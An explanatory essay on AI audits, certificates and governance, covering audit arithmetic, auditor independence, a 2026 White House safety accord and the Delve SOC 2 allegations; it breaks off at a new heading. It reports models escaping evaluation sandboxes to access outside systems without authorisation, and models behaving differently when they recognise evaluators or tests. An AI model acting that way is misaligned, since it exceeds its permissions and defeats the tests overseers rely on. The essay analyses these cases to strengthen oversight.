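# Independent technical expertise in AI auditing, certification and governance

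## What AI audits and certificates are

An AI audit is a structured check of a company's claims or practices against stated criteria, and it ends in an opinion that other people rely on. A certificate is a formal statement by an outside body that a product, process or organisation meets a standard. Both come from older trades, where accountants audit company books and engineers certify lifts because investors and passengers cannot do the checking themselves. AI companies have taken up both practices for much the same reason. A hospital that buys a chatbot, or an official who must judge whether a model is too dangerous to release, mostly has to rely on what someone else found. How far they can rely on those findings depends on who did the checking, what that person saw and the criteria or standard they applied.

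### From a claim to someone who relies on it

An assurance claim is a statement meant to make others trust a system. For example, a company might sell hospitals an AI agent (a program that uses a language model to look things up and take actions on its own) to answer patients' billing questions. The company makes an assurance claim when it tells the hospitals that the agent never reveals one patient's records to another.

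No test can establish that an agent "never" leaks information, so someone has to turn that claim into criteria an auditor can check. One criterion might be fewer than one leak in 10,000 conversations when users try to trick the agent. Another might be that the company has a written procedure for finding leaks and follows it. Both are fair readings of the claim, but a company could meet either one and fail the other, so whoever picks the criteria decides much of the result before the audit starts.

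The auditor then gathers evidence, which might involve reading conversation logs, interviewing engineers, going through old test records or attacking the agent directly. Time and money allow only a sample of any of these. From the sample, the auditor forms an opinion, usually a narrow one, that the company met specific criteria for one version of the agent on particular dates. A purchasing manager sees that opinion as a badge on a web page, an insurer may use it to price a policy, and a regulator may accept it as proof of compliance.

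Detail is lost at every step. For example, Desai (2026), who runs Schellman, a firm that sells security and AI assessments, warns in *Schellman CEO* that when an evaluator agrees to a narrow scope that leaves out the major risks, customers may take a favourable report for an endorsement of the whole system. The auditor of the billing agent may have tested it by text in English, while the hospital may run it by telephone in Spanish. The hospital would then have no evidence about the system it is using, even though nobody had lied.

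### The kinds of check

An evaluation is a test or analysis of what an AI system does, and it need not be part of an audit. In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, reported an experiment in which its researchers gave leading models the same tasks while changing the identity that the user presented. The journalist Krywko recounts in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the models adapted to their audience. The effects were small on average, but with apparent AI lab employees the answers tended to be more cautious and the reasoning longer and more critical. Transluce measured the models' behaviour but did not judge whether a company met a standard.

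An audit needs a standard to judge against and a verdict on whether it was met. For example, an outside firm might report whether a developer ran the tests for dangerous capabilities that its published safety policy promises before each release. Evaluations can serve as evidence, along with documents and interviews.

In certification, an outside body issues a formal statement that the certified company can display, such as an AIUC-1 certificate for an AI agent. In accreditation, a recognised body examines the certifier itself and formally finds it competent and impartial. When the United Kingdom Accreditation Service accredits a firm to certify how companies manage AI, its assessors examine how that firm works, but they do not test anyone's model. A buyer who reads "accredited" on a vendor's page can easily miss this difference.

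Practitioners also classify checks by the checker's relationship to the company being examined. In a first-party check, the company examines itself, as when a developer's safety team tests whether a new model will help with weapons. A second-party check is done by someone with a direct interest in the deal, usually the customer, as when the hospital's IT department tests the billing agent by attacking it before the hospital signs the contract. A third-party check is done by an organization that is neither seller nor buyer, such as the assessment firm Schellman. A check still counts as third-party if the company being examined pays for it, which is often the case.

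Internal audit does not fit these labels neatly. Schuett (2023), in *AGI labs need an internal audit function*, defines it as a specific team that continually assesses an organisation's risk management, reports directly to the board of directors and is organisationally independent of senior management. It is still a first-party check, because the company employs the auditors, but they are further removed from the work than engineers who test their own model.

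### Procedures and behaviour

Two audits of the billing agent could have the same title but examine very different things. One auditor might check the company's procedures, including whether it ran its leak test before every release, whether a named person signed off, and whether engineers fixed the problems the test found. Another might test the agent directly, using a script that simulates ten thousand patients trying to trick it into leaking information and counts the leaks.

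An audit of a company's procedures and a test of its product can give different results. A company with perfect records can ship an agent that leaks information if its leak test is poor, because the procedural audit establishes only that the company ran the test. A three-person start-up with no paperwork may have a sound agent and still fail that audit. Most of the familiar business certificates based on standards from ISO, the international standards body, are management-system certificates, which attest that an organisation follows certain procedures, not that a product performs to a given level. ISO's main AI standard is also a management-system standard.

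Procedure audits are still useful. A system test covers one version on one day, and developers change their models often, so sound procedures are a large part of the reason to expect next month's version to behave as well as this one. Some things that matter, such as who has the authority to stop a release, can't be found by testing the model. An auditor can also do both. Desai points to a joint offering from the AICPA (the US accountants' professional body) and the company AIUC, which pairs an accountant's examination of security controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

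Neither sort of audit settles whether the auditor was right. Checking that requires ground truth, meaning facts about the system that someone has established independently of both the developer's claim and the auditor's opinion. For the billing agent, ground truth would be the number of real leaks over the following year, pieced together from patients' complaints and the hospital's logs.

For the most capable models, incidents provide a little evidence of whether an auditor's judgement was right. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and accessed outside systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. If an auditor had certified those environments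 as sealed, the incidents would have proved the auditor wrong, and the owners of the outside systems could look for traces in their own records without relying on the developer's word. But this evidence arrives late, and nobody knows how many incidents go unnoticed.

A test result may also be misleading. Transluce's experiment raises this concern because a model that is more careful with lab employees could do well in tests they run and worse with the public. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning traces, the intermediate steps they write out before answering, that they had recognised the person they were talking to. This is no longer visible in newer models.

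### Independence and expertise

The term "independent expert" combines two separate properties, independence and expertise. The US securities rule on the accountants who audit company books, which Deloitte's *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants* reproduces, distinguishes them by requiring auditors to be "qualified and independent of their audit clients". To secure independence, the rule restricts financial, employment and business ties between accountant and client, and limits the other services the accountant may sell to the client. These restrictions don't make anyone more competent, since a person with no ties to a company may still know nothing about how its product works.

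All four combinations of independence and technical expertise occur in AI. Transluce had both in the August experiment, because its researchers know how to probe a model and work for their own laboratory. A developer's red team, the employees who attack the company's models to find weaknesses, may well know more about those models than anyone outside, but its members answer to the people whom their findings might embarrass. An accounting firm can be independent but lack expertise. If it has no ties to the developer and no staff who have trained or attacked a model, it can establish that a biosecurity test took place, but it cannot judge whether the test would have caught a dangerous model. A consultancy has neither property if it writes a company's AI policy from a template, never examines the model, and then awards the company a badge for having a policy, though the badge may look much like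 anyone else's.

Desai distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand model behaviour and attack scenarios, from assurance professionals, who are practised at examining governance, internal controls and the evidence for them. Desai argues that neither background qualifies a person to assess every aspect of an AI system. Desai has an interest in the matter, because Schellman stands to gain if buyers come to demand accredited assessors, but the argument on this point holds regardless.

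The two properties can also conflict. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that AI companies host embedded evaluators, outside experts with staff-like access and the right to publish what they find. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who reports having audited around 30 AI companies, agrees that outsiders learn little from documents alone and told Krywko that "these auditors need access to people, primarily". But he also expects auditors who get a desk, a badge and an invitation to Friday drinks to find it hard to criticise colleagues who have become almost friends. In his view, the time with staff that teaches auditors how a company works also makes them less independent.

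### Who does the work

As of December 2026, four kinds of organisation check frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. AI developers have their own safety teams and, according to Desai, have largely been responsible for evaluating their own technology. Non-profit evaluators such as METR and Transluce test models from outside and, increasingly, from inside. Accounting and security firms have moved into AI from financial reporting, cybersecurity and privacy, and bring decades of professional rules on competence and quality review. Government institutes, including Britain's AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US Commerce Department, test models largely by agreement with the developers.

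Krywko reported in September 2026 that no standard exists for what a rigorous audit of a frontier model entails, and schemes for grading audits, such as AI Assurance Levels, are still only proposals. A security firm and a non-profit laboratory could therefore do entirely different work and each give a developer a document labelled "independent assessment".

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies put independent assessment at the centre of US policy on frontier AI. Executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which has one page of text and one of signatures. Trump adopted "Super Intelligence" as the administration's new name for AI in general by executive order the same day, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

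The accord has four layers. Companies are to run internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, with attention to cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats. An internal team is to make sure that those controls work. Each company is also to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). An independent board committee is to receive reports from the other three layers and make sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

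So the outside check examines the company's controls, which makes it closer to a procedure audit than to a system test, though "auditor or evaluator" could cover either. "As intended" presumably means as the company intended. The clause on the internal team covers only part of Schuett's definition of internal audit. It has the team report to a board committee but includes nothing about independence from senior management.

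Desai observes that the text does not define who qualifies to do the outside assessment or what independence requires, and has no rule for conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of vastly different rigour. The wording would not clearly exclude the consultancy with the template. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) adds that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and need not publish the findings.

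The companies also face no requirement to comply. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reported no enforcement mechanism. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* judges the safeguards sensible but dismisses the document as a pledge that relies on the words "believe" and "should". According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the signatories wrote that it may in time make sense to turn the steps into law.

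The September text also had no dates. Officials and the six companies added some on 3 December (the December list has SpaceX in place of xAI), which Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee to review compliance. There is no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company can meet the December deadline on auditors by signing a contract with one.

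The auditor's task has also shifted a little. In September, the outsider was to assess whether the company's monitoring works. In the White House statement, which Reuters quotes in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agree to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety". A firm that does the monitoring is badly placed to give an independent opinion of it. The change may just be loose drafting, but the contracts will have to specify which task the auditor has.

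It is also odd that the companies are to hire auditors a month before their own minimum standards are due, since an auditor needs criteria to audit against. An auditor hired that early could help write the standards. Desai describes a very similar case, in which a firm reviews controls it helped to design, and says the firm's objectivity "deserves scrutiny".

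## How much a passed audit tells the reader

Some of the auditors hired under the White House accord will eventually report that a company has passed. How much a reader should trust that result depends largely on two rates that certificates rarely include: the detection rate, which is the share of real faults of a given kind that an audit finds, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of sound systems that it wrongly faults.

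### The arithmetic of a pass

Suppose 1,000 AI systems are audited and 200 of them are unsafe, meaning they have a serious fault of the kind the auditor is looking for. A careful auditor catches 90% of the unsafe systems and wrongly fails 5% of the sound ones. The auditor therefore passes 20 unsafe systems and 760 sound ones, so about 2.6% of the 780 certified systems are unsafe.

A careless auditor has the same false alarm rate but detects only 20% of unsafe systems, and so passes 160 of them along with the same 760 sound ones. About 17% of this auditor's certificates, which look the same as the other auditor's, belong to unsafe systems. A buyer who ignored audits and picked a system at random would face a 20% risk of getting an unsafe one, so the careless audit is barely better than none.

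In general, let p be the share of unsafe systems among those that come for audit, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate. An unsafe system passes with probability 1 − d and a sound one with probability 1 − f. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the chance that a system with a certificate is unsafe:

P(unsafe | pass) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

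If d equals f, the formula returns p, and the certificate carries no information, however many systems the auditor fails. A high detection rate is therefore no use on its own. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, want auditors to report both rates, because anyone can reach perfect detection by flagging everything. A certifier who checks nothing and passes everyone also leaves the reader with p. For example, TrustARC (formerly TRUSTe) often certified websites' privacy policies without making any checks, according to *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025).

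The detection rate also falls when a system grows and the audit does not. In *More Claims, Less Evidence*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) assembled documents from factual claims they already knew to be true or false. Half the documents were entirely accurate and half contained two false claims. A simulated checker examined five random claims in each document and passed the document if all five were true. With 10 claims per document, 82% of the documents that passed were accurate. With 80 claims, 94% of the documents passed, but only 53% of those were accurate. To get back to 80%, the checker would have needed to examine 40 claims per document instead of five. The simulated checker never misjudged a claim it examined, so a real one would do worse.

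### Trying several auditors

A developer that fails an audit may be able to hire another auditor and publish only the pass. Suppose a careful auditor has a 10% chance of passing an unsafe system. If the developer goes to three such auditors whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes the system is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. A sound system will almost always pass at least one of the three audits. The table shows how this affects the certificate's value, assuming throughout that 20% of systems are unsafe and the false alarm rate is 5%.

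| How the developer got the certificate | Unsafe share of certified systems |
|---|---|
| One careful auditor (d = 90%) | 2.6% |
| Any pass from three careful auditors, independent errors | 6.3% |
| Any pass from three careful auditors who give identical verdicts half the time | 4.5% |
| Any pass from two careful auditors and one careless one (d = 20%), independent errors | 17.3% |
| One careless auditor | 17.4% |

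If one of the three auditors is careless, developers with unsafe systems will usually end up with that auditor's certificate, and the careful auditors will make almost no difference.

A certificate doesn't show whether the system failed earlier audits. A system that failed two careful, independent audits and then passed a third has about a 90% chance of being unsafe. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that evaluation reports describe how the developer selected the auditor and address possible "opinion shopping". A reader who knew the number of attempts could recalculate the chance that the system is unsafe.

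A developer can also submit several versions of a product to the same evaluator. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites Singh and colleagues, who documented that Meta privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on users' votes, before it released Llama 4. The highest of 27 noisy scores tends to overstate how good the winning variant is.

Most of these calculations assume that auditors make independent errors. If all three auditors make the same errors, the second and third repeat the first one's verdict, so the developer gains nothing by shopping around and the unsafe share stays at 2.6%.

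Shared errors are harmful in the opposite case, where a cautious buyer requires a pass from all three auditors. If the auditors' errors are independent, about 0.03% of the systems that pass all three audits are unsafe. If the auditors give identical verdicts half the time, the share is about 1.4%, nearly fifty times higher.

Ghanem and Al-Bander note that audit teams have begun to use AI agents to test controls, and AI judges do seem to share many of their errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The nine models were worth about two independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine equally accurate but independent judges would have been right 99.99%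 of the time when they agreed.

Using better models may not make their errors less correlated. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones had more closely correlated errors. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance.

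Ghanem and Al-Bander use a model from reliability engineering in which each reviewer misses 10% of faults. If reviewers who share components with the audited system also share a blind spot covering more than 1% of faults, one reviewer with fully independent errors is worth more than any number of reviewers who share that blind spot. The model's parameters are assumed rather than measured, and human audit firms may share fewer blind spots than language models do. But firms that run the same public test suites will all miss whatever those suites leave out.

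### What a run of clean tests shows

Auditors who test a system directly often report that they found no failures. If they ran n independent tests, they can rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. A system that fails at rate r has a (1 − r)ⁿ chance of passing all n tests, and this chance falls to 5% when r is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who report zero complications, for samples of more than 30 patients.

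If an auditor tests a hospital billing agent in 5,000 conversations and finds no leaks, they can be 95% confident that it leaks less than about six times in 10,000 conversations. To show with the same confidence that it leaks less than once in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 conversations without a leak.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how often a faulty model would pass red-team tests. A model that produces a harmful output once in 1,000 prompts has a 0.7% chance of passing all 5,000 tests in an audit. If it does so once in 10,000 prompts, the chance is 61%. Clean results are good evidence about common faults: for a harm that occurs once in 100 prompts, 299 clean tests are enough to keep the chance of a false pass below 5%. But none of the eight public test suites that Kaur reviewed has more than 2,100 prompts, which is too few to stay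 below 5% even for a harm that occurs once in 1,000 prompts.

The 3/n figure also holds only if the tests are independent and the tester notices every failure. Test writers often produce many prompts from a few templates. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, Kaur's correction reduces 5,000 tests to the equivalent of about 1,500 independent ones, and the limit rises to roughly 0.2%. If the tester also overlooks half of all leaks, that limit doubles.

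A passed audit puts a limit on failures only for the kind of case it tested. If the auditor finds no leaks in English text conversations, the system could still leak often in Spanish phone calls.

A system that behaves differently under test can invalidate the calculation. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) describes a system that fails 6% of the time in real use, above the permitted limit, and faces an audit of 400 tests. If the system cannot tell the tests from real use, it has a 0.2% chance of being certified. If it recognises half the tests and fails less often on those, the chance rises to 8.7%, and if it recognises all of them, the chance is 74%. These figures are calculated rather than observed, but Transluce's finding that leading models adapt to the user's apparent identity is a reason to take them seriously.

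### Why the detection rate has to come from outside

The certificate does not state the auditor's detection rate, and a reader cannot work it out from the auditor's pass rate. The careless auditor in the first example fails 8% of applicants. A careful auditor would also fail 8% if only 3.5% of its applicants were unsafe. Their pass rates are identical, but about 17% of the first auditor's certificates go to unsafe systems, compared with only 0.4% of the second's. To tell the two auditors apart, a reader would need to know how many applicants were really unsafe, which is what the audits were supposed to determine.

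A second opinion does not solve the problem, because two auditors with the same blind spot will agree. A description of how thorough the audit was helps only a little. Under the grading scheme that *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes, a pass at the third of four levels means that the conclusion is "highly likely to be true". At that level, auditors directly verify every material part of the company's safety case and keep monitoring for years. That should raise the detection rate, but how much it does so is an empirical question that readers cannot settle from the grade.

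The only way to find out how much a passed audit tells the reader is to test the auditor on cases where the right answer has been established independently, such as systems with planted flaws, and count how many the auditor gets right. For tests of dangerous capabilities, Kaur suggests using a reference model known to have the capability. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect the capability, and that without this figure "a null result cannot be weighed at all".

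A few systems with known faults can usually distinguish the careful auditor from the careless one. Given five systems known to be unsafe, the careful auditor would catch at least four about 92% of the time, and the careless auditor less than 1% of the time. Showing that a good auditor is very good takes more cases, since one who caught 20 out of 20 might still be missing up to 14% of such faults. The test also needs some sound systems, to measure false alarms. The known faults have to be about as hard to find as real ones, because easier faults would make the measured catch rate too high.

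Auditors who measure their own detection rate may find it lower than they hoped. *CleanScore* (2026) presents a method for checking whether a model does better on a benchmark's published questions than it should, and tests that method on artificial advantages of known size.

With 200 questions to audit and 200 for comparison, the full procedure detected a ten-point advantage only 13% of the time on one benchmark and 36% of the time on another. Because of low rates like these, the researchers planned a larger audit.

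### Waiting for incidents

If harms are frequent and visible, nobody needs to measure detection rates, because bad auditors will be found out when the systems they passed cause harm. Suppose each auditor has 100 certified systems in use, and each unsafe system causes an average of one traceable incident a year. The careless auditor's clients would have about 17 incidents in the first year and the careful auditor's two or three, and buyers would soon notice.

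If the harm is rarer, and an unsafe system has a 1% chance of causing a traceable incident in any year, the careless auditor's 100 clients would have about one incident every six years. There would be a 42% chance of no incident in the first five years, and it would take about 17 years for the chance of at least one to reach 95%. Over the same 17 years, the careful auditor's clients would have a 36% chance of at least one incident, so a single incident would not show which auditor was careless. With only six clients, which is closer to the situation in frontier AI, the careless auditor could expect to wait about a century for the first incident, and by then the models, the test methods and the auditor's staff would have changed many times.

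Driverless cars present the same difficulty on a larger scale. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated that developers would need hundreds of millions of miles of driving, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, a rate of no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which again follows from the rule of three. Developers can at least count a car's miles and crashes, whereas a leaked medical record may never be traced to the agent that leaked it.

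Even a complete count of incidents would depend on the quality of the clients as well as the auditor's skill. If only 2% of a careless auditor's applicants were unsafe, 1.7% of the systems it certified would be unsafe, a lower rate than the careful auditor's when 20% of applicants are unsafe.

### Buyers who cannot judge what they bought

Economists call goods of this kind credence goods, because buyers cannot judge their quality even after using them. The idea goes back to *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973), where the typical example was repair work. A driver whose car runs again cannot tell whether it needed the new part. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites a Swiss study which found that the average person was a third more likely than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family to have one of seven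 major operations.

An audit is also a credence good. The hospital cannot tell whether its billing agent is safe or whether the auditor looked hard enough to find out. A year without a known leak could follow a thorough audit, a poor one or none.

In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, markets keep experts honest if customers are alike, if it makes sense to get the diagnosis and the repair from the same expert, and if customers can either verify what the expert did or hold the expert liable for doing too little. Asking a mechanic for the old part is a way to verify the work. The equivalent for an audit would be asking for the test records, which a certificate leaves out. Liability is a weak safeguard where harm is rare or hard to trace.

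If buyers treat all certificates alike, developers with something to hide will also choose careless auditors. In the earlier example of 1,000 systems, if all 200 unsafe ones go to the careless auditor and the sound ones divide equally between the two auditors, nearly 30% of the careless auditor's certificates go to unsafe systems. A system with that certificate is then more likely to be unsafe than one picked at random from the 1,000.

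Certificates can be uninformative even when the certifier is competent and nobody is deceived. In *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (1999), Alessandro Lizzeri showed that a monopoly certifier may do best by revealing only whether quality meets some minimal standard, and a certificate of that kind reveals nothing if every seller meets the standard.

For example, suppose products' value to buyers is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the certifier gives the same badge to every seller who pays. Buyers know this, so they pay the average value, 50, for a product with a badge and assume that a product without one is worthless. Every seller is then willing to pay up to 50 for the badge, and the certifier can collect nearly that much from each. If the certifier published exact quality instead, sellers of poor products would stop paying. It would earn the most by charging 25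 and selling to the better half, which would bring in a quarter as much revenue.

The result rests on strong assumptions. There is only one certifier, which can measure quality perfectly and commits in advance to a fee and to a rule about what it will reveal. Quality is fixed, and each seller knows its own. Buyers understand the certifier's rule and assume that any uncertified seller has the lowest possible quality.

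Several of these assumptions fit AI badly. Developers decide how much to spend on safety, so quality is not fixed. *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) found that when sellers choose their quality, a certifier improves both buyers' information and the goods themselves, though quality stays below the level it would reach if buyers were fully informed. Developers also do not fully know how safe their own models are. *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024) models sellers who do not initially know their product's quality and whose costs may depend on it. The certifier's most profitable design leaves some sellers uncertified, and a regulator can get more information to buyers by making the certificate less precise, because more sellers then buy and disclose it.

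A certifier that issues only a pass-or-fail badge is not necessarily self-serving. Such badges are common in older industries. *Coarse Grades*, by Harbaugh and Rasmusen, notes that pass-or-fail certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratory typically keep the exact test results confidential.

The assumption about competition matters most for policy because AI developers can already choose among several auditors. Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure, but buyers in that model know what each certifier's certificate means. If buyers of AI systems do not know the auditors' detection rates, they cannot reward the better auditor, and more competition may just give developers more chances to pass.

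## Assurance claims that take the place of evidence

Buyers who do not know an auditor's detection rate have to rely on what they can see, usually a badge, a percentage or a list of respectable names. Any of these may be based on careful work, on work that addressed a different question, or on no work at all, and the buyer sees much the same thing in each case.

### What a SOC 2 report is

Many US software companies struggle to sell to large businesses without a System and Organization Controls (SOC) 2 report, in which a licensed accountant examines and gives an opinion on the controls that a company uses to protect its customers' data. The examination can cover any combination of security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type I report covers whether the controls were well designed on a given date, and a Type II report also covers whether they worked over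 several months.

The company describes its systems, lists its controls and signs a statement that the description is accurate. The accountant decides how to test each control, records the results and writes the opinion. Customers rely on the accountant's work, since the company could have supplied the rest on its own.

Amy Pawlicki, a vice-president of the AICPA, explains in the Journal of Accountancy article *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* that a SOC 2 examination gives the same level of assurance as an audit of financial statements. She adds that it is "not a certification", although some vendors sell it as one.

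### The allegations against Delve

Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and similar examinations. In March 2026 an anonymous writer, who claims to work for a former client, accused Delve of writing the auditors' conclusions itself (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*). The writer drew on a spreadsheet that Delve had accidentally left public, with links to hundreds of clients' draft reports.

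DeepDelver counted 494 SOC 2 reports in the leak and found the same sentence about device security in 493 of them. All 259 Type II reports stated that the client had no security incidents, no significant changes in staff roles and no departing customers during the audit period, so nobody could test the related controls. The sentence about incidents was missing the same word in every report. Some drafts contained the auditor's tests, results and final opinion before the client had described its systems.

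Real tests would be very unlikely to give such uniform results. If each company independently had a 95% chance of going three months without a significant change in staff roles, the chance that all 259 would do so would be about two in a million.

DeepDelver also alleges that the platform offered clients ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place, and that Delve filled in proof of training and device checks for employees who had done neither. Clients could publish a "trust page" listing their security measures before they had done any work. The page for DeepDelver's own company listed data recovery exercises and a penetration test, in which hired specialists try to break into a system, but the company had done neither. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), hundreds of companies may be relying on reports without real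 testing behind them if the allegations are accurate.

Delve denies all this. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, the company says that it issues no reports, and that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and sign the final reports. It attributes the shared wording to standard sets of controls, and describes the ready-made minutes as templates for customers to edit. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that the founders called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign". They also claim that someone bought Delve's services "under false pretenses" and copied internal data to use against the company, according to a summary of press reports by Observatorio Global UDLAP.

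This defence may well explain the shared wording, since companies that adopt the same controls could describe them in the same words. It does not explain why a draft would contain the results of tests that no auditor had yet run. Delve's best answer is that the leaked files were only drafts, so the auditors could have done their own tests and rewritten the results before signing. The signed reports and the auditors' working papers would show whether they did.

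Corporate Compliance Insights stresses that the allegations remain unproven. Press coverage in March and April 2026 described reactions from customers and investors, but no charges or rulings by any authority. Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that one client, the dictation company Wispr Flow, ran an internal audit and found gaps "between policy and implementation". This finding concerns the client's own security and does not establish that anyone at Delve committed fraud. In a later statement, Delve repeated its denial and announced changes and new support measures for customers.

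### What the accountants did

Accountants had complained about template reports before the allegations became public. In a February 2026 Journal of Accountancy article, *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, Terry O'Brien of Schellman said of some high-volume providers that "you can compare any five of their reports" and find that only the client's logo has changed. Schellman competes with those providers, but anyone with five of their reports can check the claim.

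The AICPA's guidance since then deals with very similar practices, though it does not name Delve. In April the AICPA warned accountants about business deals with companies that sell SOC 2 software. *SOC engagements*, in the Journal of Accountancy, explains that an accountant's independence may suffer if the software company sets the audit fee, imposes the deadline or supplies most of the clients. Advertising that guarantees a clean result may break the profession's rules, even if the software company places it.

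The AICPA also changed how accountants check one another's work. Firms in its peer review programme are reviewed once every three years, according to its *Peer Review Summary* (2025). A reviewer who reads only one SOC 2 file may not notice a template report, because the copying shows only when reports are compared. In May 2026 the AICPA advised reviewers who see signs of trouble to compare several engagements, often about five. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests can lead a reviewer to class the work as "nonconforming". The firm may then have to revise its quality controls or let an outsider review finished engagements. From June, AICPA staff planned to contact the leaders of reviews at firms that do SOC 2 work.

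Comparing reports takes little effort and should catch crude copying. It will be less effective against a firm that varies the wording, which is now easy with a language model, and it does not cover people who sign reports without belonging to the programme. Pawlicki says such people are breaking state law, so state authorities are responsible for stopping them.

### Accuracy figures that nobody outside had checked

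A company can also publish an accuracy figure without having an auditor check it. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the attorney general of Texas have each acted against AI companies over accuracy claims.

| Company and product | What it told customers | What the authority alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntelliVision, face recognition | Among the most accurate on the market, with zero gender or racial bias | Not in the top 100 algorithms in US government tests; error rates varied by sex and region of birth | FTC consent order, final in January 2025 |
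| Workado, detection of AI-written text | 98% accurate | 53% accurate on general-purpose text | FTC consent order, final in August 2025 |
| Pieces Technologies, AI summaries of patients' records | Fewer than one "severe hallucination" per 100,000 | Figures "likely inaccurate"; no measured rate published | Texas settlement, September 2024 |

No court made findings in any of these cases. In a consent order, a company accepts restrictions on its conduct without admitting the FTC's allegations, and no judge hears the evidence. Pieces denied wrongdoing and said it had represented its error rate accurately.

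IntelliVision also told customers that it had trained its software on millions of faces. The FTC alleged that the images came from about 100,000 people, and that the company had used software to generate variants of those images. IntelliVision had submitted algorithms to the government's face recognition tests, so the FTC could compare the accuracy claim with outside results, which customers could also have looked up.

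IntelliVision also did not specify what it meant by "bias", which could be unequal error rates, unequal treatment or something else. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, argued in a concurring statement that a company leaving such a word undefined must be able to support every reasonable reading of it.

Workado's product was meant for ordinary writing, such as blog posts, but the FTC alleged that its model was trained only on academic text. The 98% accuracy figure may have held for academic text. The 53% accuracy on general-purpose text is little better than chance, at least if half the samples were AI-generated.

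The gap between 98% and 53% accuracy matters a great deal to a student whose essay is flagged. Suppose a teacher runs 100 essays through the detector, five of them AI-written, and it is equally accurate on both kinds. At 98% accuracy, it would flag about five AI essays and two human ones, so roughly 28% of the flagged essays would be human-written. At 53%, it would flag about three AI essays and 45 human ones, so 94% of the flagged essays would be human-written, about the same share as if the teacher had picked essays at random.

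Pieces sold software that summarised patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff, and at least four large Texas hospitals were giving it patient data in real time. Its claim that severe errors occur less than once in 100,000 summaries would have been extremely hard to establish by testing. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 summaries without a single severe error. If a clinician needed ten minutes to check each summary against the patient's chart, the work would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years for one person working full time. An automated checker would be faster, but someone would have to measure how many errors it misses. The rate also depends on what counts as "severe", so a company can lower it by narrowing the definition.

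The settlement imposed no fine. It requires Pieces either to explain what any such figure means and how the company calculated it, or to hire an independent auditor and keep its advertising in line with the auditor's findings. The first option lets hospitals judge a figure for themselves, while under the second they again depend on how good the auditor is.

### Clearview's panel

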